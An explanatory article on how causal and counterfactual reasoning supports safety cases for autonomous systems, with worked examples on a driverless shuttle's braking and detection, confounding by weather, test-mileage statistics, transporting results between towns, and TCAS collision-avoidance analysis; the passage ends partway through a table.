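# Causal and counterfactual reasoning in assessing the safety of autonomous systems

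## What has to be shown when an autonomous system is called safe?

An autonomous system is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions without continuous human control. Driverless cars are the best-known example, but drones, underwater vehicles and many industrial and household robots also qualify. Causal reasoning about such a machine concerns what makes it behave as it does and what would happen if it were changed. Counterfactual reasoning concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, for example if a car had braked a second earlier or a person had been driving. Both matter to safety because calling a machine safe is a prediction about situations it mostly hasn't met yet, and a record of past failures covers only situations it has already met.

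Robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems. The regulation centres on the safety case (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers will have to give evidence that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News (2026), that they drive at least as well as a competent human.

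### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice goes back to the nuclear industry of the 1950s.

The operator of a small driverless shuttle that carries passengers through a pedestrianised town centre might claim that it is acceptably safe on that route, by day and at dusk, at speeds up to 15 km/h. Nobody can check such a broad claim directly, so the safety argument divides it into smaller ones: that the engineers have found the ways the shuttle could hurt someone, that the design or operating rules reduce each of these risks far enough, and that the shuttle remains safe if it strays outside the conditions it was designed for. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) arranges the top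 of the argument in much this way. The bottom of the argument is the evidence, which for the shuttle might include braking tests on a closed track, records of how often its software detected pedestrians, simulations of a crowded market day and an independent engineer's review of the list of hazards.

Assumptions connect the evidence to the claim, and the claim can depend heavily on them. Suppose the argument includes the statement that the shuttle stops within two metres once it brakes. The braking distance is roughly v²/(2μg), where v is the speed, g the acceleration due to gravity and μ the coefficient of friction, a measure of tyre grip. From 15 km/h that gives about 1.3 metres on dry paving, if μ is 0.7, and almost 9 metres on ice, where μ may be 0.1. The track test is therefore good evidence only if we also assume that the paving will be dry. Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to validate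 their assumptions about brakes and road friction and to write them into the case.

Defining "acceptably safe" is a separate and hard problem. The same guidance takes the definition as given, but warns that people may tolerate different levels of risk from a machine and from a human operator, so comparing the two directly may not settle what is acceptable. The operator also has to keep revising the argument while the system is in service, because new software, new routes and data from the field all alter it, as Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues point out in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a report on a 2024 seminar of researchers and industrial engineers. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) goes a little further and treats the safety case as a shared understanding of how to manage safety, of which the document is only a part.

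### Operating conditions, hazards and triggers

The stated setting, called the operational design domain, consists of the roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which the makers designed the system. Defining it takes judgement. In Hawkins and colleagues' example of a shuttle bus, a description that lists only "people" leaves out differences between children and adults that affect safety, so the two need separate entries. For an office robot, "walls" is too coarse, because a lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may fail to detect a translucent wall. But every added distinction multiplies the combinations that engineers have to analyse, and on an open street nobody can list every scenario.

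The argument therefore has to extend from the situations that engineers examined to others that they did not, and that extension is only as reliable as their understanding of why the shuttle behaves as it does. This is one reason why Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend causal models of both the system and its environment, which they expect to support more rigorous statements about whether a set of safety requirements is complete.

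A hazard is a potential source of harm. For the shuttle, the obvious hazard is failing to stop for someone in its path, but braking hard when the path is clear is also a hazard because it can throw standing passengers to the floor. Either can result from a fault, such as a loose cable, a failed memory chip or a programming error that corrupts a speed reading. They can also happen when nothing is faulty, for example when the camera delivers a sharp picture but the software, running as designed, doesn't detect a person in a dark coat against a dark shopfront.

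The car industry has separate standards for these. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, and ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in what the designers specified or limits in how well the system performs. In the 2021 draft of that standard, ISO concedes that one could regard an insufficiency as just another systematic fault, but holds that the remedies differ. A spare camera on the shuttle helps if the first is prone to breaking, but if the software cannot tell a dark coat from a dark shopfront, it will probably miss the same person with a spare camera too.

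An insufficiency can remain harmless for months until a triggering condition turns it into hazardous behaviour. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* defines a triggering condition as a condition in a driving scenario that initiates a reaction of the system and may end in a hazardous event. Glare and rain are typical examples. People can also create triggering conditions, and the draft standard mentions a user who opens a door and blocks a sensor's view. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) reports what experts thought might make a lidar system produce a false negative, meaning that it misses an object that is there. The experts named occlusion, where something hides part of the object, and truncation, where part of the object lies outside the sensor's view. They also proposed a longer causal chain in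 which weather changes the road surface and the light, these change the reflections in the scene, and the reflections lead to misses. Their answers form a small causal theory, and any link in it could be wrong.

### From sensing to action

A self-driving car responds to a pedestrian through a chain of processing that engineers usually call sense, plan, act. Cameras and lidar collect raw data. Perception software turns the data into an internal model of the street, with the position and speed of everyone in it. Planning software uses that model to choose a path and a speed, and the steering, motor and brakes carry out the choice. Troubitsyna and colleagues split the chain into four steps (sense, understand, decide, act), which usefully separates the raw data from its interpretation.

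The planner's only information about the street comes from the internal model. Hawkins and colleagues base a method of hazard analysis on this. For each decision, they combine the possible real states of the world with the states the machine's model might record and the actions open to the machine. For the shuttle, one combination is a pedestrian on the path, no pedestrian in the model, and an unchanged speed, which results in a collision. If the pedestrian is in the model and the speed is still unchanged, the collision looks the same from the pavement, but the failure is in planning rather than perception, so better cameras would not prevent it. Because the same collision can have different causes, the guidance defines a hazardous scenario by the situation and the decision alone, and treats the contents of the internal model as a hypothesis about the cause.

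Several parts of the chain are learned components, usually neural networks, whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it out as rules. The shuttle's pedestrian detector would be one. Its makers showed it a large number of labelled images and adjusted it until its answers matched the labels. No line of code defines a pedestrian, so an inspector can't find a mistake by reading the definition. According to Troubitsyna and colleagues, both sensing and decision-making now usually rely on machine learning. The new UN rules at least prevent the system being assessed from changing through learning on the road, since manufacturers may not rely on systems that modify themselves in this way, as Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* notes.

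Even a fixed network has no safety level of its own, because safety is a property of the whole system. A detector that misses a person in one camera frame in a hundred may do no harm if it finds the same person in the next frame. A detector with the same average miss rate could be lethal if its misses came in long runs and always involved people in wheelchairs.

### Three kinds of question

Suppose the operator finds in the shuttle's records that it has sometimes missed pedestrians, and wants to know whether misses are more common at dusk. The records alone can answer this if they include the time and who was actually there. This is a question of association, that is, of which things tend to occur together. Association does not show which of two things causes the other. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) illustrates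 this with a camera and the brightness of an object. Knowing that the light was poor makes a miss more likely, and knowing that there was a miss makes poor light more likely. We know that a miss cannot change the light, but the statistics alone do not show this.

An operator who asks whether brighter headlights would reduce misses is asking about an intervention, meaning the effect of making a change. The operator cannot tell from records of dusk and daylight alone, because dusk may bring tired commuters in dark coats as well as poor light, and headlights affect only the light. The direct way to find out is to fit brighter headlights to some shuttles, picked at random, and compare them with the rest. Gansch and colleagues note that where this is impractical or dangerous, analysts can sometimes get the answer by combining old records with a diagram of what causes what. The diagram supplies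 information that the records lack, so any error in it carries over to the answer.

Suppose the shuttle failed to detect a pedestrian at dusk. Whether it would have detected her with brighter headlights is a counterfactual question, and even a flawless trial of the headlights may not answer it. Say the trial shows that the detector misses exactly 10 pedestrians in 100 with the present headlights and 6 in 100 with brighter ones. The brighter headlights might let it detect 4 of the 10 and make no difference for the other 6, who were half hidden behind a kiosk. Or they might let it detect all 10 but, through glare off the wet paving, make it miss 6 other people it would have detected with the present headlights. Both possibilities give the same trial results, so the chance that brighter headlights would have made the shuttle detect this pedestrian could be anything from 40 to 100 per cent. Narrowing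 that range requires knowledge about her case, such as where she stood, what she wore and how wet the ground was. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) is about what analysts can still learn when the data do not fix a single answer.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions on a ladder, with association on the lowest rung, intervention above it and counterfactuals at the top. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he matches the rungs with seeing, doing and imagining, and states that answering a question requires information from its own rung or a higher one. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can therefore also predict the effects of interventions, but observation alone is not enough to predict them, however much data there is. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) applies the ladder to driving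 software, using questions from every rung to test vision-language-action models, which take in images and text and produce driving actions.

### Which claims need which question

Many statements in safety cases read like plain observations but are claims about causes. "Dusk is a triggering condition" is one, since a triggering condition is by definition something that brings about the hazardous behaviour. Limits on the operating domain also imply causal claims. Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022), in *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, give the example of a system that does not operate when precipitation reaches 10 mm an hour and the temperature is at or below freezing. The rule is meant to prevent dangerous loss of grip, and they want designers to check that it does.

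| Claim about the shuttle | Kind of question | What the claim says |
|---|---|---|
| The detector missed 6 in 100 pedestrians at dusk last winter | Association | How often two things occurred together |
| Poor light is a triggering condition for misses | Intervention | Changing the light would change the number of misses |
| Staying in the depot in freezing rain prevents skids | Intervention | The rule itself lowers the risk |
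| The new detector software makes the shuttle safer | Intervention | Installing it reduces harm, with all else left alone |
| Poor light caused Tuesday's miss | Counterfactual | In better light the shuttle would have detected her |
| A careful driver could not have avoided the collision | Counterfactual | The same event with a different driver would have ended the same way |

Safety work after deployment uses different rungs of the causal ladder. The draft UN rules require manufacturers to monitor their systems, investigate safety-relevant occurrences and use what they learn to refine their account of the hazards, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Monitoring produces rates. Investigators ask a counterfactual question when they ask whether a different design would have prevented an occurrence. Engineers who then change the design for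 the whole fleet rely on a prediction about the effect of that intervention.

The claim that a system is "at least as safe as a competent driver" is harder to classify because it can mean two things. It may mean that injuries in the town centre would not rise if shuttles replaced minibuses with competent drivers, which is a claim about an intervention on the traffic as a whole. It may also mean that a competent driver would have done no better in each collision, which is a series of counterfactual claims about single events. A fleet could meet the first standard but fail the second, for example if it had fewer collisions overall but any attentive person would have avoided several of them.

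## Why can test results and failure rates not settle the matter?

Test results and failure rates cover only the conditions a system has already met, but an operator usually has to decide about something slightly different, such as a repair, a new software release or a move to a second town. Whether the old figures still apply depends on why the failures happened, which a count of failures does not show. For some claims, though, a good count is enough.

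### Confounding: the light and the weather

Suppose the shuttle's operator has complete logs of how brightly lit each pedestrian was and whether the software detected them, and is considering brightening the camera images before the detector processes them. Gansch and colleagues work through a similar case with invented probabilities, so it shows what can happen but not how often. In their example, the weather is sunny 60 per cent of the time, rainy 30 per cent and snowy 10 per cent, and the luminance of an object (the intensity of the light coming from it) is low, medium or high.

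| Share of objects missed | Low luminance | Medium luminance | High luminance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In sun | 4.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| In rain | 7.5% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| In snow | 11.0% | 9.0% | 10.5% |
| All weather, as observed in the logs | 8.2% | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| All weather, if luminance is set from outside | 5.75% | 5.1% | 5.85% |

The detector does worse at high luminance than at medium in sun, in rain and in snow. Yet in the logs as a whole, it missed the smallest share of objects at high luminance, 4.8 per cent, compared with 8.2 per cent at low luminance.

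Weather is a confounder here, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect and so distorts the association between them. In sunny weather, objects are brighter and there is no rain or snow to hide them from the camera. Sunny weather accounts for 82.5 per cent of the high-luminance records but only 20 per cent of the low-luminance ones, while snow accounts for 2.5 per cent and 40 per cent respectively. Comparing bright records with dim ones therefore also means comparing mostly sunny conditions with much snowier ones.

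What the operator needs is the miss rate if something set the luminance without changing the weather. Pearl writes such an intervention as do(L = high), where L stands for luminance. In a causal diagram of the example, arrows run from weather to luminance, from weather to misses and from luminance to misses. The intervention deletes the arrow from weather to luminance, because the weather no longer determines the light, and leaves the other two in place. The miss rate after the intervention follows from the adjustment formula:

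P(miss | do(L = l)) = Σ_w P(miss | L = l, W = w) × P(W = w)

We multiply the miss rate at the chosen luminance in each kind of weather w by how common that weather is, and add the results. For high luminance this gives 0.6 × 4.0 + 0.3 × 8.0 + 0.1 × 10.5 = 5.85 per cent. The observed rate uses the same three miss rates but weights them by how common each kind of weather is among the bright records, P(W = w | L = l), which gives 0.825 × 4.0 + 0.15 × 8.0 + 0.025 × 10.5, or about 4.8 per cent. Both figures are correct, but only the first is the miss rate we would expect if luminance were set high in all weather.

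The choice between them affects the design. An engineer who trusts the correlation will build a correction that pushes pictures towards high brightness, and in Gansch and colleagues' example this raises the overall miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent. An engineer who uses the adjusted figures will aim for medium brightness, which lowers it to 5.39 per cent. Per 10,000 objects, that is 16 more misses or 11 fewer. The first correction fails because software can brighten a picture of a snowy street but cannot stop the snow. (The example also assumes that brightening a picture affects the detector just as more light on the object would. On a real camera, brightening a dark picture also amplifies its noise, so an engineer would have to test this.)

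The adjustment formula gives the right answer here because weather is the only common cause of luminance and misses. If well-lit shopping streets also had fewer parked vans hiding pedestrians, the type of street would be a second confounder, and an operator whose logs left it out would get a wrong answer even with a correct calculation. Adjusting for too much can be just as harmful. A camera lengthens its exposure in poor light, and the longer exposure blurs moving people, so an analyst who holds exposure time fixed removes part of the effect under study. Koopmann and colleagues point out that the information in a causal diagram lies in its missing arrows, since a missing arrow rules out an influence that a drawn one would only allow. Miss rates alone cannot show that leaving out an arrow is justified, so the analyst also needs knowledge of cameras and streets, or an experiment.

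### How far must a fleet drive?

Sometimes the operator only has to show that the current system, without any changes, meets a safety target. This does not require a causal diagram, but serious failures are so rare that the system may have to travel an enormous distance before there is enough evidence.

Suppose the target is an average of at least m = 3.85 million km between collisions. Consider a fleet that is only just too dangerous, with a chance of 1/m of colliding in any given kilometre. If each kilometre is independent of the others, the chance that this fleet drives n kilometres without a collision is (1 − 1/m)^n, which for large m is very nearly e^(−n/m). A clean record is convincing only if such a fleet would be unlikely to produce it. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, "unlikely" means a chance of at most 0.05. Solving e^(−n/m) = 0.05 gives

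n = m × ln 20 ≈ 3.0 × m

The fleet must therefore drive about three times the target distance, or roughly 11.5 million km, without a collision. If it has one collision, the multiplier rises from 3.0 to about 4.7 and the required distance rises to about 18 million km, even if the fleet is much safer than the target requires.

The distances are far longer for deaths. *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, took the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. Driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (about 440 million km) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or some 8.8 billion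 miles. Safer cars would have to drive even further for an equally precise estimate, because there would be fewer deaths to count.

The same problem arose earlier in commercial aviation. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, considered the claim that an aircraft system causes fewer than one accident in a billion hours. By the formula above, supporting that claim would take three billion accident-free hours, or more than 300,000 years for a single aircraft. Strigini (2025) recalls in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, that the flying a manufacturer can do before certification adds almost nothing to the confidence people already had.

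The amount of test driving needed to support a safety claim therefore depends heavily on the assessor's confidence before the test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) quantify this in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*. They note that 95 per cent confidence in the classical sense means that a car worse than the target would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of so clean a record, not that the car has a 95 per cent probability of meeting the target. To obtain that probability, they used a Bayesian method, which updates a prior degree of belief with the test results. Their version is deliberately pessimistic. The assessor states only a partial belief, for example 90 per cent confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, and the calculation then uses the least favourable set of beliefs consistent with it. An assessor with that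 90 per cent confidence needs 69 million miles without a death to support the claim that the car is as safe as a human driver, while one with only 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million.

The same clean record can be more than enough for one assessor and far too little for another, because they held different beliefs about the car's safety before the road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest that strong prior belief might rest on a simple backup system, built without machine learning, that brings the car to a safe stop when the main software fails. The belief that the backup would prevent a crash is causal, so accepting a short road test as sufficient depends on causal knowledge that the mileage does not provide.

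### What a change does to the record

The calculation also assumes that every kilometre carries the same risk and that the outcome of one does not affect the next. Neither assumption holds exactly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, a 2022 paper on conservative Bayesian assessment, considers an assessor who doubts that a car's performance on successive miles is independent. The doubt is reasonable because if the shuttle passes the same kiosk a thousand times in the same noon light, the thousandth pass provides very little evidence beyond the first, although both add the same distance to the total.

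A software update is a more serious problem. *Certified Control* (2021) takes the strict position that any change to the code invalidates statistical evidence from miles driven. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires reliability claims to rest on tests of the same software version. Statistical models of how software improves across versions may give some confidence in a new one, but the paper considers reusing old data probably infeasible for learned components, because nobody can explain well enough how they work. A programmer who changes a line of ordinary code can often trace what depends on it, but retraining a detector on more pictures of wheelchairs may change how it responds to prams, and the training procedure doesn't identify such side effects.

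If a death occurs during testing, the manufacturer will have to redesign the car, and Zhao and colleagues observe that the redesign could make the data on deaths obsolete. This may not always happen. They allow that a simple safety backup, left unchanged, might largely determine the reliability of the whole car and keep it roughly constant while the learned parts change. They call this a first approximation, because new driving software will also expose the backup to new kinds of emergency. Deciding whether the approximation holds requires knowing which part of the car prevents which crashes.

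The same difficulty arises when the software stays the same but its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) look for a middle course between keeping all the old evidence and discarding it. In their example, a car has driven in a city through autumn and winter without failure and will now drive there in spring and summer. Difficult scenarios, such as those with rain or poor visibility, make up 14 per cent of the winter driving and 9 per cent of the summer driving. On that basis, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. Under pessimistic Bayesian reasoning, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then count as about 120 failure-free summer ones.

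Each additional winter scenario also adds less confidence as the winter record grows. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence that the car fails in fewer than one summer scenario in a thousand is 84.4 per cent without any winter evidence and 89.9 per cent with 1,000 winter scenarios. More winter driving hardly raises it further, because it is limited by the assessor's doubt about whether summer is no worse than winter. That doubt is partly about causes. Fewer rainy days make summer safer only if rain leads to failures. If the detector's main weakness is children on scooters, the car could do worse in July, when more of them may be out.

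### Carrying results to another place

Researchers in causal inference use the term transportability for the problem of when an effect or rate measured in one population holds in another, and how to correct it when it does not. The correction resembles the adjustment formula. For example, the detector from the luminance example might move to a mountain town with 30 per cent sun, 30 per cent rain and 40 per cent snow. If the detector's behaviour in each kind of weather and the link between weather and light stay the same, the operator can keep the old miss rates for each condition and replace the old weather shares with the new ones. The overall miss rate rises from 5.5 to about 7.5 per cent, even though the detector has not changed. Medium luminance is still the best setting, at 6.75 per cent, but high luminance is now slightly better than low.

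Reusing the old rates for snow assumes that snow hides people from the camera in the same way in both towns. That assumption fails if the mountain snow is deeper or the skiers wear white, and no amount of data from the first town would show this.

The same problem arises with technologies other than vehicles. *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026) simulates an experiment in which an AI tool helps people find software defects, but helps experienced people less. The average benefit depends on who took part, so a company with experienced staff cannot simply adopt the figure from a trial on novices.

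Knowing how a measure works helps us judge where it will work. Koopmann and colleagues compare a rule based on the causes of skidding with a general rule to keep at least five metres from other road users. The general rule may lower the average danger in a test, but it gives no assurance about a car that swerves on an icy road with nobody else around, because keeping a distance from others does not improve grip.

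Insurers must quote a price for covering a driverless fleet in a new city before it has driven there. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, used 648 crashes of Waymo robotaxis over about 116 million miles in four American metropolitan areas to estimate rates for Miami, Boston and Denver. The method uses maps, population figures and human crash records to learn which places resemble one another, since central Phoenix may have more in common with central Austin than with its own suburbs. Pooling the cities predicted crashes much better than treating each one alone. Jang calculates that detecting any advantage of the learned measure of resemblance over simpler ones would take data from about twelve cities. With only four, an insurer has to justify its choice of measure on other grounds.

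Applying simulation results to the street also means transporting them to a quite different setting. According to *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), ordinary simulation leaves out rare physical events, the exact behaviour of brakes and motors, and human reactions, among other things. The paper calls for statistical or formal links between simulated and real-world claims. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) shows what engineers assume when they check a simulator against recorded drives and then trust it for everything else. Suppose an engineer has checked a simulator for the shuttle's present braking software, and its error there is at most ε. For new software that brakes later, the error may be as large as ε + δ, where δ is the extra error allowed for extrapolating. The recorded drives provide little evidence about δ, since no pedestrian in them reacted to a shuttle that braked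 late. The paper describes the assumption that δ is small as indispensable, only partly verifiable and able to fail without any sign.

### Where a measured rate is enough

Counting failures is still useful, and advocates of causal methods can overstate their case. If a system and its surroundings stay the same, its past failure rate is a direct estimate of its future one, whatever caused the failures. For example, if a shuttle has collided once every five million kilometres, we can predict that it will keep colliding at about that rate as long as it is unchanged and on the same streets, even if we don't know why it collides.

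The distances needed to assess common outcomes are also achievable. Kalra and Paddock found that a few million failure-free miles would be enough for injuries and for crashes in general. Jang cites Waymo's disclosures of 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. The 648 crashes in Jang's data are enough to estimate the overall crash rate to within about 8 per cent, if one treats the crashes as independent. Deaths are harder to assess. At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about two deaths in 200 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall short of their standard of 275 million miles without one.

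Some machines have failure-rate targets that are easier to demonstrate. Zhao and colleagues consider vehicles that inspect offshore rigs, where a failure rate below one in a thousand miles might be acceptable. A few thousand failure-free miles can demonstrate that rate, or fewer than a thousand if there is strong prior evidence of a good design. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes another approach, by Bishop and colleagues, in which an operator starts with a small fleet and expands it in stages. At each stage, the operator claims only that the fleet will probably get through a limited further period without failure. Safe operation during that period then supports the next expansion.

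Strigini defends the mileage calculation on similar grounds. The calculation assumes that nothing changes, which is normally wrong, but this assumption gives the best possible case for the evidence. If a manufacturer's claim fails even in that case, it will also fail under realistic conditions, so it can be rejected without causal analysis.

A bolder version of the opposing view holds that the results of driverless fleets are already clear enough to act on. A surgeon quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* argues for rapid expansion on public health grounds, citing more than 39,000 deaths a year on American roads, while a forthcoming book on driving intelligence argues the opposite. The surgeon treats driverless cars as an intervention that works, which is a causal claim about replacing human drivers. Crash counts can support that claim only if they are compared fairly with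 human driving, as fleet studies try to do. A large difference in crash rates makes confounding a less convincing objection. If easier roads alone explained a fivefold gap, difficult roads would have to make up at least five times as large a share of human driving as of driverless driving.

Failure rates can describe the system as it is, but claims about what a change would do are causal. With accurate records and sound statistics, an operator can state how often the present release collides on its present streets, or whether it has met a numerical target there. Association alone can also justify some warnings. The invented detector misses 8.2 per cent of objects at low luminance, so an operator has good reason to expect more misses when a shuttle is in dim light, even though the weather causes most of the problem. Whether slowing down would then protect anyone is a causal question, and so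 is whether results from a simulator or another city will hold. A randomised trial, such as the headlight trial, can answer some causal questions with simple counting, because chance decides which shuttles get the change and so breaks any link with the weather. Applying the trial's result to another town still requires a causal argument.

The assumption that surroundings are unchanged can include a causal claim that adding vehicles will not change how people behave. If the operator increases the number of shuttles in the town centre from five to fifty, the software and the streets stay the same, but pedestrians who have learned that the shuttles always stop may start stepping out in front of them. The rate measured with five shuttles will not include the effect of this behaviour.

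## How is a "what would have happened" calculated?

To calculate what would have happened in one particular case, an analyst needs a model of how that case came about. The usual choice is a structural causal model, a set of equations that show how each variable results from its direct causes and from background factors. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define it by four parts:

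- the variables that the model explains, such as the shuttle's speed
- the background factors, which come from outside the model, with a probability for each combination of their values
- a diagram with an arrow to each variable from each of its direct causes
- an equation for each variable, X_i = f_i(PA_i, U_i), where PA_i stands for its direct causes and U_i for its own background factor

The equations are deterministic, so once the background factors have their values, every variable has exactly one value. The only uncertainty is about the background factors. Koopmann and colleagues trace this determinism to Pearl's idea that relationships in nature are deterministic when described in enough detail. An intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the value x and leaves everything else unchanged.

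The causal Bayesian network in the luminance example is less detailed. It gives the probability that the detector misses an object in snow, but has no equation that determines which objects it misses. This is enough to predict how an intervention would change the miss rate, but generally not enough to answer a counterfactual question about one missed pedestrian.

### One collision in three steps

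Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the shuttle and the shuttle hits her. A simple model of the event has five variables: the shuttle's speed V, its distance D from her when she steps out, the time R before the brakes act, the deceleration A once they do, and the speed W at which the shuttle reaches her. The software sets V. Background factors determine D, R and A, so the deceleration, for instance, depends on how slippery the paving is. The equation for W comes from physics. The shuttle covers a distance VR before it starts braking, which leaves D − VR to brake in, so

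W = √(V² − 2A(D − VR))

If the quantity under the root is negative, the shuttle stops in time and W is 0.

According to its log, the shuttle was travelling at 4 m/s (about 14 km/h) when she stepped out 5 metres ahead. The brakes acted after 0.5 seconds, and the shuttle hit her at 2 m/s. The operator wants to know whether it would still have hit her if it had been travelling at 3 m/s. Pearl's method for such questions has three steps.

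1. **Infer the background factors from what happened.** The shuttle travelled 2 metres before braking and slowed from 4 to 2 m/s over the remaining 3 metres. Its deceleration was therefore (4² − 2²)/(2 × 3) = 2 m/s². Dry paving would have allowed almost 7 m/s², so the paving was probably slippery.
2. **Change one equation.** The analyst sets V to 3 m/s and leaves the other equations as they are.
3. **Recompute, keeping the inferred background factors.** The shuttle now covers 1.5 metres before braking and 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 metres while braking. It stops after 3.75 metres, 1.25 metres short of her.

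The first step ties the calculation to that particular collision. An engineer who skipped it and assumed dry paving would find that the shuttle stops after about 3.2 metres even at 4 m/s, so there would be no collision. An engineer can also use the inferred values to test other changes. If the brakes had acted 0.2 seconds sooner on the slippery paving, the shuttle would still have hit her, but at only 0.9 m/s.

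Often the log is incomplete, and several sets of background factors fit it. The first step then yields a probability for each set instead of a single value for each factor. Suppose the log does not record when the brakes acted. A delay of 1 second followed by a deceleration of 6 m/s² would also have produced an impact at 2 m/s, and in that case braking 0.2 seconds sooner would have stopped the shuttle in time. If this explanation and the earlier one are the only candidates, and the weather report makes this one three times as likely, the probability that earlier braking would have prevented the collision is 75 per cent. In general, the analyst adds up the probabilities, given the evidence, of all the sets of background factors for which the changed model has no collision.

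The question also has to specify when the change takes effect. If the shuttle had been driving at 3 m/s for the previous ten seconds, it would have been 10 metres further back when she stepped out. The calculation above instead assumes a slower shuttle at the same spot, 5 metres away. Researchers who replay recorded crashes with a different driver face a similar choice.

### What experiments leave open

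Physics provides the equation for braking, but nobody has a comparable equation for whether a neural network would have detected someone in different light. Engineers can run a trial, but each pedestrian in it encounters only one kind of headlight. Similarly, Pearl notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that nobody can rerun an experiment to see how patients who took a drug would have done without it.

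Airliners carry a system called TCAS that tracks nearby aircraft and, if one becomes a threat, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Engineers assess collision avoidance systems like this largely in simulated encounters, which they can run twice, once with the system and once without it. They count near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision. The main measure of safety is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

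Suppose 1,000 encounters produce 10 near-collisions without the system and 2 with it, a risk ratio of 0.2. Let a be the number of encounters that end in a near-collision either way. By subtraction, 10 − a encounters end in a near-collision only without the system, 2 − a only with it, and 988 + a in neither case.

| | Near-collision with the system | No near-collision with the system | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
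| Near-collision without the system | a (unresolved) | 10 − a (prevented) | 10 |
| No near-collision without the system | 2 − a (induced) | 988 + a (safe either way) | 990 |
| Total | 2 | 998 | 1,000 |

None of these numbers can be negative, so a is between 0 and 2. The system therefore prevents between 8 and 10 near-collisions and induces between 0 and 2. The two rates fix only the difference between prevented and induced near-collisions, which is always 8. A larger trial would make the totals more precise but would not determine a. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) draws a similar distinction in describing Pearl's ladder, between the marginal distribution of each outcome (the totals in the table) and the joint distribution of both (the cells).

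One way to get an exact count is to assume monotonicity, meaning that the system never turns a safe encounter into a near-collision. Then 2 − a must be 0, so the system prevents exactly 8 near-collisions and leaves 2 unresolved. The rates cannot confirm this assumption, because the system could cause some near-collisions and still reduce the total. They would refute it if there were more near-collisions with the system than without it.

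The other way is to run each encounter twice with the same flight paths, pilots and sensor errors, changing only whether the system is on. This is the three-step calculation with the first step already done, because the computer has stored all the background factors. Chludzinski (1999) describes an evaluation of an early version of TCAS in which engineers compared each run with the "planned encounter", meaning what would have happened without TCAS. In 639 encounters, there was a near-collision even though both pilots had responded properly. The engineers could then check whether TCAS had failed to prevent each near-collision or had caused it.

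### Unresolved and induced risk in aviation

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, ran 500,000 simulated encounters under several conditions. They drew the encounters from a statistical model of American traffic, built from nine months of radar data covering some 24 million flight hours. Without TCAS, about 3 encounters in 1,000 ended in a near-collision. The simulated pilots either reacted to an instruction after five seconds or ignored it. The table shows the results for version 7.1 when both aircraft carried it.

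| Per 100 near-collisions without TCAS | Both pilots follow instructions | One pilot ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | 1.28 | 5.34 |
| Induced | 0.31 | 4.27 |
| Total with TCAS (the risk ratio) | 1.59 | 9.61 |
| Prevented | 98.72 | 94.66 |
| Range for induced, from the rates alone | 0 to 1.59 | 0 to 9.61 |

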